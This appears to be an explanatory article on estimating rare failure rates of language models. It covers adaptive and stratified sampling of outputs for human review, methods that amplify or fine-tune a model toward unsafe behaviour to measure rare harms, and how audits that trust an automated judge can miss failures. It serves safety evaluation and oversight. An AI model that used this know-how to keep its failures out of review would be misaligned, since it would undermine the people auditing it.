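In the best case, on data with about one match per 3,000 pairs, OASIS needed 83% fewer labels than existing methods to reach the same accuracy. Stratified sampling with proportional quotas did barely better than random sampling, because it left very few labels for the small strata that contained most of the matches. The same method had been hard to beat on AttributedQA, where failures were common. On a balanced dataset of tweets, all the methods performed about equally well.

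### Starting from a poor score

Bad initial scores reduce accuracy more when the sampling rule never changes. Marchant and Rubinstein compared calibrated probabilities with raw scores that couldn't be read directly as probabilities. The raw scores made a fixed importance-sampling rule much less accurate, but they harmed OASIS less because it learned from the labels. In one run, though, OASIS needed about 4,000 labels for its estimated match rates to settle and about 8,500 for its sampling probabilities.

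Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, extended the approach to other measures, including accuracy and recall. Their formula shows why recall is so hard to estimate by random sampling. If a share $\epsilon$ of the pool is positive and the true recall is $r$, the variance with $n$ random labels is about

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n\,\epsilon}.$$

With one positive in 1,000 and a recall of 90%, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 36,000 labels.

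The newer method divides the pool into 256 groups by score and arranges them in a tree, so that a label in one group also changes the predictions for nearby groups. Marchant and Rubinstein tested it on seven pools, including credit card fraud and insurance claims. With 2,000 labels, it had the lowest or tied for the lowest error in estimating the F-measure on six of the seven. On a pool of product records with about one match per 1,000 pairs, random and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored likely matches. When the initial scores were accurate, a fixed rule did about as well as the adaptive ones.

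### Making one model fail more often

These methods choose which inputs to test. A model can also give different responses to the same prompt, only a few of which are harmful. Several 2026 methods estimate how often harmful responses occur by making them more common and then correcting for the change.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur without changing the model. The method starts many responses at once and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses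 that fail.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look suspicious, so they represent 1% of the model's behavior. If the method continues 500 copies from that group and 500 responses from the rest, each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.002% and each ordinary response a weight of 0.198%. If 50 of the suspicious copies become toxic, they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. One toxic response from the ordinary group would add nearly twice as much. The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless, but it can vary widely.

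Zixuan Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 0.00124% of the time for one prompt. Their best version averaged 0.00129% over 40 runs of 14,336 responses each. The reference value of 0.00124% is uncertain, because it rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Single-run estimates had a standard deviation of 0.002 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. Direct sampling would need about twice as many responses for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was worse than direct sampling, because an unfinished story often shows no sign that it will become toxic. The better versions first grouped stories by the model's internal activity and switched to the toxicity score later.

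Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead exaggerate the difference between a model before and after safety training. If $p_M$ is the probability of the next token before the training and $p_N$ is the probability after it, the amplified model uses

$$p_\alpha \propto p_M\left(\frac{p_M}{p_N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the trained model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original one. Values above 0 make the model less safe than the original. For example, if training cut the chance that the model writes insecure code from 1% to 0.1%, $\alpha = 1$ would raise it to about 10%.

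The method first tries several values of $\alpha$ without labeling any outputs and picks one at which failures should be common. It then labels 1,024 outputs at that value. The failures among them give both a failure rate $\hat P_*$ and a slope $\hat s$, which is the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing output changes with $\alpha$. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, the rate at any other value $\beta$ is

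$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{\hat s(\beta-\alpha_*)}.$$

In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at $\alpha_* = 4.5$, a rate of 12%. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. Raising the slope from 1.5 to 1.65 would lower the estimate from 0.0032% to 0.0014%.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, including some for failure rates of only a few in 100,000. On complete functions, the worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance weights on the same outputs. These worked well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the trained one. When it didn't, one estimate was about 1% of the true rate and another was 11 times too high.

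People could realistically label 1,024 outputs, so this method is more practical for human grading than most of the others. But each batch covers only one type of failure, and the method needs full token probabilities from both models. The experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code that a program could check.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing the model's weights until the target event becomes common. The method was tested on two small models, for events as rare as one in a billion. When the event was the presence of particular tokens and its rate was below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such rare events were typically within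 a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

### Estimates that are too low or too high

An error by a factor of 16 could be far more serious in one direction than the other. An estimate that is too low may lead a company to release a dangerous model, while one that is too high may only waste time on extra safeguards. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that makes this choice explicit. If $q$ is the true rate and $p$ is the estimate, the penalty is

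$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-a}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $a$ controls the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high get the same penalty when $a = 1.5$. When $a = 2$, the low estimate's penalty is almost five times the high estimate's.

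The choice of how heavily to penalize overestimates and underestimates can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often small language models would predict particular tokens, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat the strongest existing one on two of three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method won because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Methods that searched for inputs that would trigger the token often found none and returned zero. A company should choose the penalty before it compares methods, so that it can't pick the penalty that gives the result it prefers.

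*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a set of test queries to the much larger number a model will receive after release. It estimates the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behavior, then uses the highest probabilities to predict how the maximum will rise with more queries. This helps a company judge whether a failure is likely to happen at all, but the worst query's risk is not the average failure rate. The forecast also depends on whether the test queries include enough extreme cases and resemble real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest checking the fit, adding uncertainty estimates and updating the forecast during deployment.

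### Failures nobody thought to look for

All of these methods except random sampling need some sign of where failures are, such as a judge's score or a difference between two models. A new kind of failure may show no such sign. Zixuan Liu and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by widening the definition of a toxic story after they had collected their samples. The true rate under the widest definition was 0.029%. Two methods that had learned to produce stories toxic by the original definition gave estimates of only 0.011% and 0.012%. The weighted ensemble's estimates were closer, between 0.029% and 0.033%, because it had always sampled from the original model.

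The newly included stories were less extreme examples of the same behavior. If the new failures were unrelated to toxicity, the ensemble would still be unbiased, but it would not selectively make extra copies of the responses that led to them, so it would probably miss them in most runs.

A defensive mixture has the same limitation. Suppose 0.1% of outputs contain an unforeseen failure, and the learned proposal never picks any of them. With 1,000 labels and $\lambda = 0.1$, only about 100 labels go to randomly chosen outputs, so the chance of finding at least one such failure is 9.5%. With 1,000 random reviews, the chance would be 63%. If reviewers find none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures of about 3% with the mixture, compared with 0.3% with random review.

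Someone also has to notice the failure. The program that grades the math problems would pass a correct answer that insulted the user, but a person reading it would probably object. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend a larger random share if a team expects to reuse its labels for another measure, and the same reasoning applies to failures the team can't yet name. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chance of finding the unforeseen failure in the example rises to 39%, and no output's weight can exceed 2.

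## The designs compared on one million outputs

In most of the earlier examples, a few percent of the outputs were failures. Severe failures are usually much rarer, so this section compares the main designs on an invented pool of 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are severe failures. A judge has sorted the outputs into three groups.

| Judge's verdict | Outputs | Severe failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
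| Flagged | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Unsure | 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Confidently passed | 990,000 | 20 | 0.002% |

The developer can buy 2,000 human labels, and we assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes. The arithmetic would be the same if the middle group were the outputs on which two judges disagree.

### Six ways to spend 2,000 reviews

A uniform random sample gives each output a 1 in 500 chance of review, so each failure reviewers find counts as 500. On average, they find 0.2 failures. There is an 82% chance ($0.998^{100}$) that they find none, which makes the estimate zero. The standard error is about $500\sqrt{0.2} \approx 224$ failures, more than twice the number the team wants to estimate.

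Reviewing only the flags uses 1,000 labels and gives 60 failures every time.

A team that reviews only the unsure group has to trust the judge everywhere else. It counts all 1,000 flags as failures, adds about 20 confirmed failures from the unsure group, and reports about 1,020. Nearly all of the error comes from the 940 false alarms among the flags. It would be more sensible to review every flag, use the other 1,000 labels on the unsure group, and trust only the judge's passes, which would give an estimate of about 80.

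The team must also review some passed outputs to get an unbiased estimate. Suppose it reviews all 1,000 flagged outputs, 500 unsure ones and 500 passed ones. In the estimate, each failure found among the unsure outputs counts as 18 failures, and each one found among the passed outputs counts as 1,980. The standard error is about 200 failures, almost all of it from the passed group.

Neyman's rule would move most of the labels to the passed outputs because they make up 99% of the pool, even though each is almost certainly fine. The rule divides labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which is about 237 for the flagged outputs, 424 for the unsure ones and 4,450 for the passed ones. Dividing 2,000 labels this way gives the groups 93, 166 and 1,741, and lowers the standard error to about 114.

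| Design | Reviews (flagged / unsure / passed) | Average estimate | Median estimate | Standard error | Root MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 2 / 18 / 1,980 | 100 | 0 | 224 | 224 |
| Flags only | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Unsure only, judge trusted elsewhere | 0 / 2,000 / 0 | 1,020 | 1,018 | 8 | 920 |
| Flags and unsure, passes trusted | 1,000 / 1,000 / 0 | 80 | 78 | 13 | 24 |
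| Even split of the second thousand | 1,000 / 500 / 500 | 100 | 78 | 200 | 200 |
| Neyman quotas | 93 / 166 / 1,741 | 100 | 75 | 114 | 114 |

Neyman's rule needs the true failure rates, but a bad guess does limited harm here because the passed group is large. If the team guessed that passed outputs failed at a twentieth of their true rate, it would still send about 1,200 reviews to that group, and the standard error would be about 130. Proportional quotas, which worked well on AttributedQA, would give a standard error of about 219, only slightly lower than that of a uniform sample.

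In the last column of the table, the design with the lowest root MSE is a biased one that never checks a confident pass. Even a team that reviewed nothing and reported zero failures would have a lower root MSE than any of the three unbiased designs, because its estimate would be off by exactly 100.

But the biased designs do well only because the passed group contains just 20 failures. If it contained 2,000, the team that trusts the judge's passes would see the same kind of data and still report about 80 failures, when the true total was 2,080. At this budget, reviewing passed outputs is a poor way to count 20 failures, but it has a decent chance of detecting a problem when there are thousands. Reviewers would find at least one of the 2,000 failures about 97% of the time with Neyman quotas and about 64% of the time with the even split.

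Estimating the count precisely takes far more reviews. A uniform sample would need about 200,000 reviews to bring the standard error down to 20 failures, and the best quotas would need about 55,000.

### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

The even split is unbiased, yet its estimate is below the true value in about 89% of runs. Each of the 20 passed failures has a 1 in 1,980 chance of review, so reviewers find none of them 99% of the time. In those runs, the estimate is 60 plus 18 for every unsure failure found. It comes to 60 about 32% of the time, 78 about 37% of the time and 96 about 21% of the time, with an average of 80. In the remaining 1% of runs, reviewers usually find one passed failure, which adds 1,980 and brings the estimate to about 2,060. The overall average is

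$$0.99 \times 80 \;+\; 0.01 \times 2{,}060 \;\approx\; 100.$$

Bias describes this average over many repetitions, but a team usually has only one sample. If the team repeated the audit every month on a new pool of the same kind, it would find a passed failure about once every eight years on average. Its estimate would be more than 2,000 failures in that month and around 80 in the others, even though the model had not changed.

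Neyman quotas make the pattern less extreme. Reviewers still find no passed failures in 96.5% of runs, but each one they do find adds only 569 to the estimate. The estimate is too low in roughly 70% of runs.

### Why ordinary intervals mislead

Confidence intervals are supposed to show this kind of uncertainty. In the most common result of the even split, reviewers confirm the 60 flagged failures, find one failure among the unsure outputs, and find none among the passed outputs. The estimate is then 78 failures, with an ordinary 95% interval of 44 to 112.

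This interval contains the true value of 100, but partly by luck. All of its width comes from the unsure group. The 500 passed outputs in the sample have identical labels, so the usual formula gives that group a variance of zero, as if its failure rate were known exactly. If the passed group contained 200 failures, the sample would still include none of them 90% of the time, and the team could publish the same interval when the true total was 280. Intervals computed this way contain the true value in about 68% of runs on the original pool, but would do so in only about 10% if there were 200 passed failures.

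The variance formula is also unbiased. The passed group actually contributes about 39,600 to the variance. Its estimated contribution is zero in 99% of runs and about 3.9 million in nearly all the others, which averages to the right figure. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their unbiased two-stage estimator on AttributedQA. Substituting the true variance raised its intervals' coverage to between 94% and 95%, but no team could do that in practice because calculating the true variance requires all the labels.

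The trouble comes from how few failures the reviewers can expect to find, not from stratified sampling. In the simulations of *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), which also used a model's predictions to improve the estimates, 95% intervals from stratified samples contained the true value between 94.2% and 96.3% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) tested the effect of the expected number of events, using simple random samples and an event with a probability of one in a million. With five expected events, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate about 87% of the time. With ten, it did so about 93% of the time. Exact intervals, which use the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve, contained the true rate about 98% of the time in both cases.

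A uniform sample of 2,000 outputs from the invented pool contains 0.2 failures on average. In 82% of runs, the sample contains no failures and the ordinary interval goes from zero to zero, so the interval contains the true value only 18% of the time.

Exact binomial intervals are easy to calculate when every reviewed output has the same weight, but harder when the weights differ. Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, has unequal weights when it estimates rates of collisions and other rare driving events. According to *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), the company's software picks out candidate events, and several tiers of increasingly expert reviewers remove the false alarms. If the first tier has reviewed half of the candidates and the last tier has reviewed four-fifths of those passed up to it, each confirmed event counts as $1/(0.5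 \times 0.8) = 2.5$. The estimate is unbiased at any stage, so Waymo can use it before the reviews finish.

The intervals were less dependable. In a simulation with 11 events on average and few of the candidates reviewed, nominal 90% intervals based on a bell curve or a bootstrap contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. The Waymo paper recommends an interval that treats the estimate as a weighted sum of random counts. Its upper end is calculated as if reviewers had confirmed one more event in the group with the largest weight, to allow for an event nobody has found. This interval contained the true rate about 97% of the time but was up to three times as wide as the bootstrap interval.

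In the common result above, the largest weight is 1,980. The same method would put the upper end of the 95% interval at about 7,300 failures instead of 112. The higher limit reflects how little 500 reviews can show about 990,000 outputs.

### Upper bounds when reviewers find nothing

Medical researchers and reliability engineers have long warned that a count of zero does not prove there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. If the sampled passed outputs include no failures, the rule of three gives a simpler upper limit on failures in that group. The even split reviews 500 passed outputs, so the 95% upper bound is $3/500 \times 990{,}000 = 5{,}940$ failures. Neyman quotas review 1,741, so the bound is $3/1{,}741 \times 990{,}000$, or about 1,706. Neither bound includes the flagged and unsure groups,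 whose failures the team has to estimate separately.

A uniform sample in which reviewers find no failures gives an upper bound of 1,500 failures for the whole pool. This is lower than the Neyman bound because a uniform sample sends about 1,980 reviews to the passed group instead of 1,741. But finding a single failure raises the uniform bound to about 2,370, even if the judge had flagged that output. In a stratified sample, failures among the flagged outputs don't affect the bound for the passed ones.

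No division of the 2,000 labels does much better than this. Using every label on passed outputs would lower the bound on that group's failures only to 1,485. Lowering it to 20, the true number, would take nearly 140,000 reviews with no failures, and a sample that large would almost certainly contain one.

Results from repeated audits can be combined to tighten the bound if the judge, the tested model and the traffic stay the same. If twelve monthly rounds of the even split found no failures among the reviewed passed outputs, the upper bound would fall from 5,940 to 495 failures in a month's passed outputs. Twelve such rounds with Neyman quotas would lower it to 142. If the team changes the judge halfway through the year, it loses this benefit because the earlier reviews cover outputs passed by a different judge.

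### How the real cases differ

The studies behind these designs had different purposes, so the best design for one study could be a poor choice for another. The table compares nine of the studies, including Transluce's survey of coding agents, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

| Work | Main aim | Chance of human review | Role of the judge's confidence | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
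| Liu and colleagues | Measure quality | Known for fixed quotas | Forms groups and sometimes sets quotas | Human labels |
| Zrnic and Candès | Measure an average or other quantity | Known, never zero | Can set each item's chance | Survey answers and recorded data |
| Kim and colleagues | Measure a very low failure rate | No human review; chance of each test known | None | Answers from a formula |
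| *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* | Measure event rates | Known for candidate events, zero for the rest | Detector scores can form groups | Trained reviewers |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Measure misbehavior | Not set in advance; checks focus on severe flags | The judge marks tough calls | The judge's verdicts, with spot checks |
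| Jung and colleagues | Get reliable individual verdicts | Zero above the threshold | Decides which verdicts stand | Human preferences |
| Zhu and colleagues | Choose which judges to call | None after the labeled audit | Verdict patterns matter more | Labels in the audit set |
| Huang and colleagues | Grade cheaply | None; doubtful cases go to a model | Decides which cases go to the model | Existing preference labels |
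| Zhang and colleagues | Find defects | Certain, within the reviewed batches | None | Full reading by people |

All of these studies use an outside reference at some stage, whether people, recorded data or a formula, because a judge's verdicts alone can't show how often the judge is wrong. Most also use a signal that is easier to collect, so they need less of that reference. Zhang and colleagues are the exception, since their reviewers read whole batches. That works for 100 conversations, but reading all one million outputs in the invented pool at one minute each would take almost 17,000 hours.

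How much a missed failure matters depends on the aim. A judge that passed all 1,000,000 outputs would miss every failure but still agree with reviewers 99.99% of the time, which would meet any target that Jung and colleagues set. Calling more models, as Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do, might get some of the missed failures flagged, but it would not show how many were still missed.

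If outputs have known chances of review, people can estimate the failure rate for those outputs but not for others. If Waymo's candidates corresponded to the flagged and unsure groups, its estimates would center on 80 however carefully people reviewed them. Waymo therefore tunes its detectors to miss as little as possible, and people remove the extra false alarms. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the detectors miss nothing. It also acknowledges that misses are hard to measure, because someone has to find a few of them among a very large number of events that the software was right to ignore.

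In the methods of Zrnic and Candès and of Li and colleagues, a judge's confidence only sets the chance that an output is reviewed, so misleading scores make the failure-rate estimate less precise. When a confidence threshold decides which outputs are reviewed, failures that misleading scores keep out of review are never counted.

Kim and colleagues' method instead relies on failures having something in common. They warn that it may do little better than uniform sampling when failures are spread out. If the 20 passed failures in the invented pool were scattered at random, 500 reviews would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 concerned one topic that made up 1% of the passed outputs, and the team spent the 500 reviews on that topic, the chance would be about 65%. The team would first need a reason to suspect the topic, and it would still have to sample the other topics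 to measure the overall rate.

The source of truth may be the hardest part to get right when failures are this rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one good output in 1,000 a severe failure. With Neyman quotas, they would make about 1.7 such mistakes among the passed outputs, and each would count as 569 failures, raising the average estimate from 100 to about 1,100. A second reviewer could cheaply check every apparent failure in the passed group, since there would usually be only a few. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, the false failures would then add only about one to the estimate. But reviewers who misunderstand the rules in the same way would confirm each other's mistakes, and checking only apparent failures can't recover real failures that the first reviewer missed.
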